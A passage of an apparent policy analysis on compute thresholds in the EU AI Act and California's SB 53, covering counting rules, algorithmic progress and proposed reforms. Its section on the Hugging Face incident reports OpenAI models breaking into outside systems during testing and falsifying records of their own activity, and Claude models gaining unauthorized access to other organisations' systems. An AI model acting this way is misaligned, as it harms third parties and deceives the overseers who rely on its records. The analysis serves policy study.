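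Designation is only useful if officials notice the right models. Since 2 August 2026, the Commission has been able to evaluate models, restrict their access to the market and fine developers up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million (Stan, 2026, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*). Its evaluation unit had 36 staff (Stan, 2026, *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*). A team of that size can't test every model below the 10^25 threshold, but it can ask for the technical documentation that most developers of models above 10^23 operations must keep.

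### Which operations count

The general rule is that developers count all the compute that contributed to the model's capabilities, including fine-tuning and the generation of synthetic training data. They must include synthetic data that they discard. They may leave out several other kinds of compute:

- training a teacher model for distillation;
- training reward models and other helper models;
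- failed experiments and research that only taught the staff something;
- safety tests;
- generating synthetic data that is publicly available.

Suppose the 70-billion-parameter model trains on 15 trillion tokens, 3 trillion of them generated by a teacher with 500 billion parameters. At 2 operations per parameter for each token, generating them took 3 × 10^24 operations, which brings the student's total to 9.3 × 10^24. If the developer had generated 6 trillion tokens and discarded half, the total would be 1.2 × 10^25, above the threshold. If the generated text were public, the operations used to generate it would not count, and the total would be 6.3 × 10^24. The teacher's own training never counts, though with 30 trillion tokens it would have taken 9 × 10^25 operations, about 14 times as many as the student's training.

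The exclusion is practical because the developer of a student model may not know how much compute was used to train someone else's teacher model. The teacher may well be above the threshold and subject to the duties itself, but the Commission does not learn from this what its students can do.

The Commission treats a company that modifies another developer's model as the provider of a new model if the modification took more than a third of the compute used to train the original. If the company can neither find out nor estimate the original figure, the limit is a third of the relevant threshold, which is 3.3 × 10^24 operations when the original model has systemic risk and 3.3 × 10^22 when it doesn't. A modified version of a systemic-risk model that exceeds the limit is also presumed to have systemic risk. For other models, the new provider has to document only its own changes.

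The European Commission's *General FAQ* describes the one-third test as a high threshold that most fine-tuning will not reach. That was a safe assumption when fine-tuning took about 1% of pretraining compute. Cursor's Composer 1.5, whose post-training took more compute than pretraining its base model, would far exceed the one-third threshold. The test is better at covering heavy reinforcement learning than the low-compute methods that gave the largest gains per operation, because a company can add tools or a short course of reasoning training and stay far below a third.

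### How better methods erode the line

Suppose the compute needed for a given ability falls by a factor g each year. An ability that took T operations when lawmakers set the threshold then takes

T ÷ g^t

after t years. Turning this around gives the time until an ability that now takes C operations falls to the threshold:

t = ln(C ÷ T) ÷ ln(g)

If g is 3, an ability that takes 10^26 operations today will take 10^25 after ln(10) ÷ ln(3), or about 2.1 years. From then on, a developer can train a model with that ability without triggering the Act's presumption of systemic risk.

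The EU adopted the Act in June 2024, two and a half years before December 2026. Software progress has weakened the threshold since then, but the estimates in the section on pretraining differ widely on how much.

| Estimate | g | Operations now needed for an ability that took 10^25 in June 2024 | Years for a tenfold fall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patel and Han, small models | 1.57 | 3.2 × 10^24 | 5.1 |
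| Ho and colleagues, pretraining | 2.7 | 8.3 × 10^23 | 2.3 |
| Round figure used above | 3 | 6.4 × 10^23 | 2.1 |
| Ho, Denain and colleagues, benchmark scores | 6 | 1.1 × 10^23 | 1.3 |

A developer still needs a third of the original compute to reach the same ability on the slowest estimate, while on the fastest the compute needed has fallen almost to the threshold for classifying a model as general-purpose.

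The formula also assumes that g is the same for every developer, which is doubtful because the gain from some improvements depends on scale. Suppose a new method is worth a factor of 10 in a run of 10^25 operations but only 5 in a run of 10^24. A developer using the new method with 10^24 operations then matches only 5 × 10^24 operations with the old method. To reproduce an old model trained with 10^25 operations, the developer needs about 1.7 × 10^24 if the gain changes smoothly between the two sizes, not the 10^24 implied by applying the factor of 10.

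A value of g measured at the frontier therefore overstates how quickly abilities become available to small developers who train from scratch, while a value measured on tiny models understates how quickly they become available near 10^25 operations.

### More models above a fixed line

Growing training budgets have the opposite effect, bringing more models over a fixed threshold, including many that are no longer near the frontier. Kumar and Manning (2025) forecast how many models will cross such thresholds in *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count*.

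They began with the world's total AI compute, which they assumed would grow about 4.1-fold a year. They assigned 40% of it to training released models in 2025 and 2026, and 30% in 2027 and 2028. They divided this compute among models of different sizes in the proportions seen between 2017 and 2023. In 2023, for example, models at least a tenth the size of the largest used 90% of all training compute. A thousand simulations, with different assumptions about growth and the size of the largest run, gave the following medians and 90% intervals.

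| Year | Total above 10^25 by year's end | Total above 10^26 by year's end | New models that year within a factor of 10 of the largest |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2025 | 45 (32–64) | 7 (3–11) | 14 (7–25) |
| 2026 | 77 (51–119) | 24 (12–38) | 15 (6–29) |
| 2027 | 117 (76–201) | 47 (27–81) | 16 (7–31) |
| 2028 | 165 (103–306) | 81 (45–148) | 15 (7–35) |

The model also reproduced the counts for 2020 to 2023, but this is a weak test because Kumar and Manning had fitted it to data from those years. Their data came from Epoch AI's list of notable AI models, which omits many lesser-known ones, so the medians are probably somewhat low. The number of models subject to duties under the Act could be lower, since some are never released in Europe.

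The 2026 forecast is hard to check because about half of the notable models have no published compute estimate. Epoch AI counted 30 models above 10^25 operations in April 2025, including six released in the previous two months. At that rate, there would be about 90 by December 2026, which is above the median forecast of 77 but well inside the forecast's interval. Growth among the largest models looks slightly slower than expected. The median forecast was two models above 10^27 operations by the end of 2026, but the highest estimate so far is 9.4 × 10^26.

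Kumar and Manning's last column gives figures for a relative threshold, which moves with the largest training run. It would cover roughly 15 new models a year throughout the period, a workload a small office could plan for. With GPT-6 Astra as the largest model, a threshold at a tenth of its training compute would be 9.4 × 10^25 operations.

But a relative threshold makes the erosion problem worse. If the threshold rises with the largest training run, at 4.3-fold a year, and the compute needed for a given dangerous ability falls threefold a year, the gap between them widens 13-fold each year. Such a threshold makes sense for monitoring the newest models, but it is a poor way to track an ability that stays dangerous after newer models have surpassed it.

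### Whether to raise or lower the figure

The EU can change the threshold without passing a new law. Article 51, as reproduced on ai-act-law.eu, requires the Commission to amend it when necessary to reflect the state of the art, for example because algorithms have improved or hardware has become more efficient.

Bertuzzi (2025) reported in *EU countries will soon be informed on updating 'systemic' AI model threshold* that France and Germany wanted a higher figure to ease the burden on their own companies. The AI researcher Yoshua Bengio was among the experts who supported a revision. In February 2026, the Commission's priorities for the year included a review of the threshold, according to LexisNexis' *EU Commission sets 2026 priorities for AI Act secondary legislation* (2026). By April, the Commission still had not committed to an update, even though tens of models were expected to cross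 the threshold within months; Bertuzzi (2026) called the figure outdated in *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test*. The EU amended the Act in May, mainly to deal with delays in other parts of it, but the 10^25 figure seems not to have changed.

Whether the threshold should rise or fall depends on its purpose. If the aim is to cover every model with the abilities that took 10^25 operations in June 2024, the threshold should fall as methods improve. With g at 3, it would now be 6.4 × 10^23. If the aim is to cover the most advanced models of the day, it should rise with the frontier. In June 2024 the threshold was a fifth of the largest known training run, Gemini Ultra's 5 × 10^25 operations. The same fraction of GPT-6 Astra's total is 1.9 × 10^26, about 300 times the threshold under the first aim.

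The Act's definition of high-impact capabilities favors the second answer, and so does the limited size of the Commission's staff. A threshold near 10^23 would cover many models. *The role of compute thresholds for AI governance* reports that more than 200 had already passed that level when it was written, up from two in 2017. But a higher threshold would leave out more models like DeepSeek-V3, which come close to the frontier with unusually little compute. Designation would then matter more, just as the number of models that might need it was growing.

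### Hooker's objection and the filter reply

In 2024 the AI researcher Sara Hooker argued against relying on compute thresholds at all. She considered fixed thresholds shortsighted and likely to fail because, as quoted in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026), "the relationship between compute and risk is highly uncertain and rapidly changing". One of her reasons is that techniques used when a model runs can change its risk without additional training.

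*Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance* (2025) raises the same concern but notes that a model as capable as GPT-4 might be unable to make good use of 100,000 times its normal inference compute. Regulators could add inference to the total, but the total would then depend on how each customer used the model, which its developer can't know before release.

In *Training Compute Thresholds*, Heim and Koessler (2024) accept much of the objection. They call compute a very crude proxy for risk, because the two are linked only through a chain of imperfect correlations. More compute tends to lower a model's loss, a lower loss tends to improve its capabilities, and better capabilities tend to increase the risk. If each of the three correlations were 0.8 and their errors were independent, compute and risk would correlate at only about 0.5. The last correlation is especially weak, since the risk also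 depends on how many people want to misuse a model and how well society can defend itself.

Heim and Koessler argue that a threshold should be a first filter. It identifies models that deserve a closer look, and tests of those models then determine what safeguards they need. The EU's Digital Services Act already uses a crude filter of this kind, requiring online platforms with at least 45 million monthly users to assess their risks. Heim and Koessler think Hooker overlooked the threshold's role as a filter and misdescribed the laws that already contain thresholds. *The role of compute thresholds for AI governance*, which Heim wrote with researchers at the Institute for Law & AI, takes the same position and adds that any threshold needs a procedure for updating it, such as a review at fixed intervals.

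The alternatives also have problems. Capability tests are closer to what regulators care about, but no standard set exists, outsiders find the results hard to verify, and a developer could train a model to do badly on purpose. A threshold in effective compute would adjust for better algorithms much as economists adjust prices for inflation. It would require an agreed value of g, however, and the estimates above range from 1.57 to 6.

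The filter reply is convincing for harmless models above the line, since their developers face extra work but can present evidence and ask to be released. It is much less convincing for dangerous models below the line, because the filter excludes them before anyone tests them. The Institute's article gives the example of MegaSyn, a drug-discovery tool that researchers set to look for toxic molecules instead of safe ones. In under six hours it produced tens of thousands of candidates, including known chemical weapons agents. The EU could not designate such a tool, because its power of designation covers only general-purpose models.

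Heim and Koessler's reply has also held up only in part. They advised regulators to count only pretraining, because fine-tuning usually added around 1% more compute, and they expected that if the link between compute and risk weakened, it would weaken gradually. OpenAI released its first reasoning model later that year. The EU's broader count is better suited to models trained with long reinforcement learning.

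## California's threshold of 10^26 operations and the 2026 models below it

The EU's threshold of 10^25 operations covers more models each year, including many that are no longer close to the frontier. California set its threshold ten times higher, but in December 2026 Anthropic disclosed that most of the models it had released that year were below that threshold, including some that had advanced the frontier. If frontier capability needs very large training runs (premise 1), a threshold of 10^26 should have covered those models.

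### What SB 53 requires

Governor Gavin Newsom signed Senate Bill 53 (SB 53), the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, in September 2025, and it took effect on January 1, 2026. The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) defines a foundation model as one that is trained on a broad set of data, produces general output and can adapt to many different tasks. A frontier model is a foundation model whose training took more than 10^26 operations. A model can therefore be among the most capable in the world without legally being a frontier model. The law doesn't cover chess engines or weather models of any size, because they aren't foundation models.

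The count includes the original training run and any later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning or other major changes. For example, if a developer uses 5 × 10^25 operations for pretraining and 3 × 10^25 for reinforcement learning, the model it releases has a total of 8 × 10^25, which is below the threshold. If the developer later trains the released model with another 3 × 10^25, the new version reaches 1.1 × 10^26 and becomes a frontier model. Unlike the EU's guidelines, SB 53 has no specific rules for teacher models or synthetic data.

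A company becomes a frontier developer when it trains, or starts to train, a frontier model. The company itself must have used, or intend to use, enough compute to meet the threshold, so one that adapts someone else's open-weight model seems not to qualify. A frontier developer is "large" if it and its affiliates had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous calendar year.

| Duty | Smaller frontier developer | Large frontier developer |
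|---|---|---|
| Publish a report when releasing a frontier model | Basic facts, such as intended uses and restrictions | Also summaries of risk assessments and the role of outside evaluators |
| Report critical safety incidents to the state within 15 days | Yes | Yes |
| Protect employees who report serious dangers | Yes | Yes, with an anonymous internal channel |
| Publish and follow a safety framework | No | Yes, with a review every year |
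| Send the state summaries of risks from internal use | No | Yes, normally every three months |
| Fines of up to $1 million per violation | No | Yes |

Most of these duties apply to individual models. A large frontier developer that releases one model above the threshold and five below it must publish a report only on the one above. The employee protections are broader because they also cover dangers from a frontier developer's smaller foundation models.

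New York and Illinois have since enacted their own laws. AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) groups them with California's as laws about transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting.

### A line that only legislators can move

In 2025 Newsom signed a law that focuses on the largest and most expensive models. A year earlier he had vetoed SB 1047, a stricter bill with the same focus and the same author, State Senator Scott Wiener. KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* quotes Newsom's veto message, in which he warned that a focus on "only the most expensive and large-scale models" could give the public a false sense of security.

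Legislators narrowed SB 53 shortly before it passed. According to an analysis by the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, they dropped a requirement for independent audits and raised the revenue threshold from $100 million to $500 million. They also excluded models below the compute threshold and removed the attorney general's power to adjust the definition.

By January 1, 2027, and every year after that, California's Department of Technology must recommend whether to update the definitions of a frontier model, a frontier developer and a large frontier developer. It must prefer simple definitions that a company can apply before training begins and that outsiders can verify. The legislature would have to pass a new law to change the 10^26 threshold, whereas the European Commission can change the EU's threshold itself.

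The legislature wrote in its findings that models from smaller companies, or models behind the frontier, might pose catastrophic risks in the future, and that California might then need more legislation. It didn't anticipate that frontier models might also fall below the threshold.

### The Hugging Face incident

In July 2026, during testing, OpenAI models broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. On August 10, Jonathan Snow of the Governor's Office of Emergency Services told a legislative hearing that the incident "did not meet the threshold" for reporting under SB 53, according to the San Francisco news site Mission Local.

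"Threshold" could mean two things here. A company has to report an incident only if it involves a frontier model, which is a question of compute, and only if it is one of four kinds of critical safety incident:

- someone gains access to a frontier model's weights, changes them or steals them, and this causes death or injury;
- a catastrophic risk becomes real and causes harm;
- the developer loses control of a frontier model, and this causes death or injury;
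- a frontier model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk.

A catastrophic risk is a foreseeable risk that a single incident will kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or do more than $1 billion in damage. The incident has to involve one of three things: expert help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon; a cyberattack or serious crime by a model without meaningful human oversight; or a model escaping the control of its developer or user. The break-in at Hugging Face fits the second category because it was a cyberattack by models acting on their own. But no public account of it mentions deaths, injuries or damage anywhere near $1 billion.

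That leaves deception, which doesn't require any actual harm. The statute excludes only deception, and only during an evaluation "designed to elicit this behavior". OpenAI was testing how well its models could hack, not whether they would deceive the company. KQED describes the exclusion more broadly, as expressly covering the kind of evaluation OpenAI was running. Mission Local reports that METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, found that the models had falsified some records of their own activity. A lawyer could argue from this that OpenAI had to report the incident, but would also have to show a materially higher risk of catastrophe.

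The state evidently disagreed. A spokesperson for the Office of Emergency Services told Mission Local that the law doesn't require AI companies to report all cybersecurity incidents, which suggests that officials relied on the definition of an incident. But the office of Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who chairs the privacy committee, calls it unclear whether companies had to report this or any other recent incident, according to Lost Coast Outpost's *What Counts as Catastrophic Risk?* (2026).

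The officials' public statements do not mention compute. But IT之家 reports that Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, said the rules did not cover the incident because they relied on a threshold of 10^26 operations. He also said that Anthropic has no access to other developers' training figures, so he is not well placed to know. KQED identifies the models as GPT-5.6 Sol and a more capable one that OpenAI had not released. Epoch AI's estimate of 9.4 × 10^26 operations for GPT-6 Astra, a later model, is evidence that OpenAI trains some models far above the threshold, but it doesn't show whether these two exceeded it.

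On this evidence, the law's definition of an incident, at least as the state reads it, was enough to exclude the Hugging Face case. The compute threshold may also have excluded it, so amending only one of these conditions may not bring similar cases under the law.

| Change to SB 53 | Reportable if a model involved took over 10^26 operations? | Reportable if the largest took between 10^25 and 10^26? |
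|---|---|---|
| None | No | No |
| Lower the compute line to 10^25 | No | No |
| Count any serious loss of control as an incident | Yes | No |
| Both | Yes | Yes |

Anthropic's incidents better illustrate how the compute threshold can limit mandatory reporting. After OpenAI's disclosure, Anthropic reviewed its past tests and found three cases in which Claude models had gained unauthorized access to outside organizations' systems, according to the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *Frontier Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Cybersecurity* (2026), a background paper for the August hearing. If the models in those cases were below 10^26 operations, SB 53 would not have required a report even if somebody had died, because it only encourages frontier developers to report incidents involving models below the threshold.

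Wiener believes SB 1047 would have covered the Hugging Face incident because several conditions could trigger the bill. It would also have required yearly outside audits, which might have revealed weak controls before an accident. The investigators of the incident needed OpenAI's permission and agreed not to assess how well the company's safeguards had worked.

### What Anthropic disclosed

On December 4, 2026, the same day that Kaplan published Anthropic's pretraining losses, McCandlish said that people outside the company generally overestimate how much compute it takes to train Claude. Some of the models below 10^26 operations were well below it. A large share of recent gains in capability had come from better algorithms. He expected progress to speed up as AI took on more of the algorithm research, even if training runs barely grew.

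This evidence is unusually direct, because leading developers normally keep these figures secret, but it is incomplete. McCandlish gave no totals for individual models and did not say how he had separated the contribution of algorithms from that of compute. According to backslashN, the count includes reinforcement learning, but it isn't clear whether it also includes synthetic data or the training of teacher models. The claim also benefits Anthropic by making it look more efficient than its rivals.

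"Most" refers to the number of models, and developers tend to release several small or mid-sized models for each very large one. In a reply to backslashN, the forum contributor Vladimir Nesov argued that the statement is consistent with Anthropic's largest models, Mythos and Fable, being above the threshold. He thought Opus 5.5 was probably above it too, and Opus 4.5 to 4.8 probably below. If he is right, SB 53 covers Anthropic's strongest models. Anthropic would be a large frontier developer and would have to publish a safety framework, but it would have no extra obligations for its many capable models below the threshold.

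Nesov had earlier estimated that the initial training of the Opus 4 models took 3 × 10^26 operations, using 8-bit numbers. If the real total was below 10^26, his estimate was more than three times the actual figure. Compute is easy to count in principle, but the public could not tell whether a widely used model was above or below the threshold until its developer chose to say. The Department of Technology is supposed to favor definitions that outsiders can verify.

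He also worked out what better methods might do next. Suppose Fable 5.0 took 3 × 10^26 operations, and the methods that became available after its pretraining are three times as efficient. A new model with the same ability would then take

(3 × 10^26) ÷ 3 = 10^26 operations,

which is exactly on California's line. SB 53 covers only models above it, so the law could lose sight of an ability that had belonged to Anthropic's largest models not long before. Both inputs are guesses, but the example doesn't need unusually fast progress.

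Training a frontier model is still expensive, even below the threshold. At the H100 prices used earlier, 10^26 operations cost about $520 million, so a model trained with half as many would cost about $260 million, not counting experiments. Premise 1 is therefore still true if "very large" means too expensive for all but a few dozen companies. But SB 53 sets its threshold at 10^26 operations, and the premise is false by that measure because a developer can advance the frontier with fewer.

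McCandlish's point about algorithms needs a similar qualification, because an efficient final run can still depend on a great deal of hardware. If Anthropic's final training runs made up the same share of its research and development compute as OpenAI's did (9.6%), a model whose final run took 5 × 10^25 operations would have required about 5 × 10^26 including research and development. McCandlish still described compute as an important foundation for AI research. He objected to rules based only on the size of a single training run.

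### Lowering the line to 10^25

When Anthropic supported SB 53 in 2025, it called 10^26 operations a starting point. Since June 2026 it has recommended 10^25 for large developers. McCandlish expects this to affect Anthropic more than most other companies, because he believes it trains more efficiently and so has more models between the two thresholds. This makes the proposal less likely to be an attempt to burden competitors, though only Anthropic can check the claim about its efficiency.

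Lowering the threshold has support in Sacramento. On December 7, Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan introduced Assembly Bill 1 (AB 1), the ASSURE Act. Mowshowitz (2026), in *RTFB*, summarizes it as a tougher SB 53 with a threshold of 10^25 operations and evaluators embedded in the companies. He endorses the bill and reports that Attorney General Rob Bonta is a formal co-sponsor. *ASSURE Act AI Safety Standards, Uniform Review, and Enforcement Act* (Bauer-Kahan, 2026) also lists two advocacy groups, Secure AI Project and Encode AI, as co-sponsors. Wiener agrees that the threshold for companies' duties should be lower.

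AB 1 would also lower the harm needed for a catastrophic risk from more than 50 deaths or serious injuries to one, and require companies to disclose incidents like the one at Hugging Face. This would change both conditions that may have kept that incident outside the current reporting rules.

David Sacks, the investor whom President Trump chose as his AI adviser, objects that a lower threshold would impose costs on smaller firms. The strength of this objection depends on how the threshold is lowered. Anthropic's proposal is for large developers, so a firm below the revenue test would have no new duties. If legislators instead replaced 10^26 with 10^25 in SB 53, some smaller firms would become frontier developers. For example, a company with $100 million in revenue that trained a model with 1.2 × 10^25 operations, at a cost of about $63 million, would have to publish basic facts about the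 model, report serious incidents and protect employees who raise concerns. Those duties would cost little compared with the training run, and SB 53's fines would not apply.

Sacks's objection is stronger against heavier duties, such as hosting embedded evaluators. Evaluators need access, office space and senior engineers' time, which would be a noticeable burden for a company with a few dozen researchers. The title *California bill would place third-party safety auditors in major AI companies* (Washenko, 2026) indicates that AB 1 aims this requirement at major companies. Washenko also reports that the bill would extend the rules to more companies, so the final revenue threshold may matter more to small firms than the compute threshold.

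A lower threshold would cover many more models. Kumar and Manning's median forecasts put about 50 models between the two thresholds at the end of 2026. The forecasts are worldwide, and some of those models come from companies that do no business in California. The forecasts also rely on outside estimates of compute. If other developers have been as efficient as Anthropic, some of the models counted above 10^26 are actually below it.

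Developers that sell in Europe already have to track whether their models pass 10^25 operations, so a threshold of 10^25 in California would require little extra measurement from them, although the European and Californian counting rules differ.

Lowering the threshold to 10^25 operations would cover the models that Anthropic has disclosed, but it would become outdated as methods improve. At the threefold annual gain used for the EU's threshold, a tenfold reduction makes up for about two years of progress. Even now, the lower threshold would miss a model like DeepSeek-V3, which took 3.3 × 10^24 operations. Legislators would have to revise the number regularly unless they gave an agency the power to adjust it.

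### Covering companies instead of models

A law can avoid counting operations by regulating every company above a certain size. The *California AI Accountability and Worker Protection Act*, a proposed ballot measure, lists several tests:

- a market value above $10 billion, with AI a substantial part of the business;
- more than $1 billion raised for AI development;
- more than $500 million a year spent on AI research and development;
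- more than $500 million a year in revenue from AI products;
- training an AI system with more than 10^26 operations, or an adjusted figure that a commission would set;
- more than 500 employees working on AI.

The measure also requires the company to develop, or have exclusive control over, systems that meet a frontier standard of capability. This should exclude a large bank or retailer that employs many AI engineers but builds nothing close to the frontier.

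Size tests work well against the gap McCandlish described. A company that spends $500 million a year on research is covered even if it trains every model with 5 × 10^25 operations, and it can't avoid coverage by becoming more efficient. Research spending also includes the experiments and helper models that a count of one model's training operations leaves out.

The research test would cover about the same companies as a threshold of 10^25 operations. A run of that size costs about $52 million at the prices used earlier. If final runs make up 9.6% of a company's research compute, as at OpenAI, a company that trains one such model a year spends about $550 million on research compute. If they make up 22.6%, as Epoch AI found for MiniMax, the company spends about $230 million and would fall below the test. A company rule can therefore also miss developers that spend less on research compute for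 each final run, though the rule doesn't become easier to avoid just because each operation achieves more.

SB 53's revenue test has a different gap. A startup can raise billions of dollars from investors and train a very large model before it sells anything. It would then be a frontier developer but not a large frontier developer, so it would not need a safety framework or face fines. The ballot measure's test for money raised would cover it.

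The main objection is that company size is an even worse indicator of danger than compute is. A large company's harmless models would face the same duties as its dangerous ones unless those duties varied with risk. The rules would miss a small company or university group with a specialized biology model, as well as a small firm that downloads a strong open-weight model and removes its safeguards. Company rules suit general models from a few rich developers, which is where Sastry and colleagues thought compute rules worked best too.

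### Capability tests

McCandlish wants regulators to consider what a model can do and how fast AI is accelerating research, as well as the size of training runs. SB 53 already takes some account of capability. It requires a large frontier developer to define the abilities that could pose a catastrophic risk, test for them and describe its safeguards. But the developer writes its own tests, and the requirement covers only models above the compute threshold.

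Using capability to decide which models the law covers would close that gap. The law would then cover any model that could carry out a serious cyberattack, whether its training took 10^24 operations or 10^27. Such a law would also have covered both OpenAI models in the Hugging Face incident, without anyone needing to know their training compute.

The criteria for California's yearly review favor compute over capability, however, because they call for simple definitions that a developer can apply before training. A purely capability-based law would also need some other rule for deciding who must test models, because it can't apply to a model until someone has tested it.

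The EU also has a compute threshold, but the Commission can designate a capable general-purpose model that falls below it. SB 53 gives no California official a similar power. Adding that power would help with models like the smaller Claude models, whose abilities anyone can see by using them. It would help less with models that a company uses only internally, and one of the two models in the Hugging Face incident had not been released. To learn what internal models can do, an official would need access to the company or a tip from an employee.

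### Baseline standards for every developer

On November 18, 2026, the Newsom administration published *AI Safety in 2026 and Beyond*, a report with dozens of recommendations to the legislature. According to *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (Governor of California, 2026), they include baseline safety standards for all developers. The administration also recommended a "kill switch" for halting dangerous models. Both ideas were in the bill that Newsom vetoed in 2024, and he still says the veto was right at the time. Mowshowitz reports that AB 1 follows the report's recommendations and goes further in places.

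A standard for everyone covers every model, so developers can't avoid it by using better algorithms. It also addresses dangerous models from smaller companies, a case that legislators set aside in 2025. If the standard included incident reporting, the state would hear about a serious accident regardless of how many operations it took to train the model.

Sacks's objection applies more strongly to a baseline than to a lower compute threshold, because a baseline would cover firms that spend only a few thousand dollars on training. Legislators had said in SB 53 that they wanted to avoid burdening smaller companies behind the frontier. A baseline that a two-person startup could meet might require developers to report accidents and avoid false safety claims, but it could hardly require outside auditors or quarterly risk assessments. The state would still need a test of compute, company size or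 capability to decide which developers have those heavier duties.

Enforcement would also be difficult. Wiener points out that anyone can already download many open models, including many developed overseas. California can regulate a company that does business in the state, but it has little influence over a foreign developer that publishes its model's weights and does no business there.

Federal law could supersede all of these proposals. Newsweek's *California Unveils AI Bills as States Tighten Rules* (2026) reports that a bipartisan draft of a Great American AI Act, not yet formally introduced, would block state and local laws on the development of AI models for three years. Some opponents of SB 1047 also prefer national rules. Representative Ro Khanna, who doesn't regret opposing that bill, wants a federal institute to regulate reinforcement learning, which he blames for the OpenAI incident.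 Such rules would apply based on a training method instead of an amount of compute, so they could cover small developers using the method as easily as large ones.

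## Proposals to slow AI research by limiting compute

Unlike the laws in Europe and California, several recent proposals would limit compute itself, to slow AI research until people understand the most capable models better. How well such a limit works depends on whether it slows progress in software as well as hardware. If researchers can find better methods with a few chips, the limit delays a given ability only until those methods make it possible with the compute allowed. The limit also slows software progress if researchers need large experiments to find better methods, or if their best methods help only in large training runs.

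### The compute behind 36 innovations

Barnett (2025), in *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models*, estimated how much compute researchers had used to develop 36 improvements to pretraining. All 36 were used in Llama 3, DeepSeek-V3 or their predecessors. Barnett chose these models because they were the leading open models of their time and their developers had described the training in detail.

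For each innovation, Barnett added up the operations needed to train every model in the original paper, including those trained only for comparison. He also recorded the combined speed of the hardware, because some methods need few operations but many chips. ZeRO, for example, spreads the memory needed for training across a cluster. It doesn't change the mathematical result, so its developers could check it without training a full model, but they had to try it on a lot of hardware. Nine of the 36 innovations needed a negligible number of operations.

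| Innovation | Purpose | Operations | Hardware speed, in H100s |
|---|---|---|---|
| Byte-pair encoding | Splits text into tokens | 9.0 × 10^18 | 0.02 |
| AdamW | Adjusts the parameters | 1.8 × 10^19 | 0.3 |
| Transformer | Network design | 4.0 × 10^19 | 0.1 |
| RMSNorm | Keeps numbers in a stable range | 1.4 × 10^20 | 0.2 |
| FlashAttention | Moves data less | 6.2 × 10^20 | 2.6 |
| ZeRO | Spreads memory across chips | Negligible | 51 |

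Barnett found that about half of the innovations would have fit under a limit equal to the compute used to train GPT-2, on the order of 10^21 operations. A limit of eight H100 chips would also have allowed about half. All the examples in the table except ZeRO fit under both limits. Eight H100s running at 30% of their top speed could repeat the transformer paper's experiments in less than five hours.

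Barnett concluded that compute caps alone were unlikely to slow algorithmic progress dramatically. He drew the same conclusion about American export controls, since rival countries already have enough chips for this kind of research.

However, among innovations that took more than a negligible number of operations, the compute used per innovation grew 2.5-fold a year (interval 1.9 to 3.4). Hardware speed grew 2.1-fold a year (interval 1.4 to 2.8). Computation per dollar grew only about 1.3-fold a year, so researchers were also spending more. If the trends continue to 2028, a typical innovation of this kind will take 10^24 operations and about 1,000 H100s. A cap at that level might then slow research, even though it would be 10 to 100 times below what frontier models used in 2025.

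### What a count of innovations leaves out

Published papers describe the experiments that worked, so Barnett's totals omit failed attempts. They also omit later tests at larger scale, the earlier research that each paper built on, and everything that closed companies keep secret. The compute actually used was therefore higher than his totals. But researchers with less compute would have used it more carefully, by running smaller experiments and stopping unpromising ones early. Compute per innovation may have grown partly because researchers use whatever compute they have.

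Counting innovations also gives a minor convenience the same weight as a breakthrough. By Gundlach and colleagues' reconstruction, a compute cap that blocked only the transformer would have prevented six times as much progress, on a logarithmic scale, as one that blocked every later component. Barnett suggests that future work should compare the resources each innovation required with how much it helped.

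That comparison may understate the effect of caps, because discovering a method and benefiting from it can take very different amounts of compute. The transformer was one of the innovations on the list that needed the least compute to discover. Researchers would still have found it under a strict cap, but it would have helped them much less than it did in the large runs of the 2020s. They might never have found Chinchilla's balance between model size and training text, which helps only in larger runs.

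### Methods that need large runs

Forethought describes algorithmic research as a search through several pools of ideas, each of which becomes available once training runs reach a certain size. On this account, more compute increases the benefit of a good idea and makes the idea easier to recognize, because a large advantage shows up even in a clumsy test. For example, someone who built a very poor transformer today would still see that it beat an LSTM.

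This picture has good support for pretraining and weaker support for later training. Reinforcement learning can only reinforce successes, so a model that almost never solves a problem learns little from trying. Small models also seem to stop improving at a lower level than large ones. But nobody has published a clean measurement of how the gain grows with compute, and Forethought calls its view on this a likely guess. Some methods help less as compute grows. For example, research that Forethought cites found that filtering the training text helps small runs but eventually hurts large ones.

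Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, show what scale-dependence could mean for a cap by comparing two formulas. In the usual one, capability is the quality of the methods, A, multiplied by training compute, T. In the other, better methods help only as far as there is compute to use them:

capability = min(A, T) × T

| Methods (A) | Compute (T) | Capability, usual formula | Capability, scale-dependent formula |
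|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 100 | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| 100 | 100 | 10,000 | 10,000 |
| 1,000 | 100 | 100,000 | 10,000 |
| 1,000 | 1,000 | 1,000,000 | 1,000,000 |

In the third row, compute stays at 100 and methods improve tenfold, but the result under the second formula doesn't change. Under that formula, better methods raise the result only when compute rises too. Cunningham and colleagues present this as an extreme case, and real methods probably fall between the two columns.

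They also offer a reason to doubt that a cap would hold back progress for long. Researchers may have found methods suited to large runs because companies kept making their runs larger. A company has little reason to look for a method it can't afford to test or use. If compute stopped growing, the same researchers might look for methods that make better use of small runs, as university groups already do to some extent. Past experience doesn't show how much they would find, because the leading companies have never had to work under a fixed limit for long.

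The size of the effect also depends on whether a policy freezes compute or reduces it. Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, uses invented numbers to illustrate a freeze. A company trains a model with 10^25 operations in 2025 and another with 3 × 10^25 in 2026. Matching the newer model with the old methods would take 10^26 operations, so the new methods look 3.3 times as efficient. If the company had kept its 2026 run at 10^25, the old methods would have needed 2.5 × 10^25 to match the resulting model, so the new methods would have looked 2.5 times as efficient.

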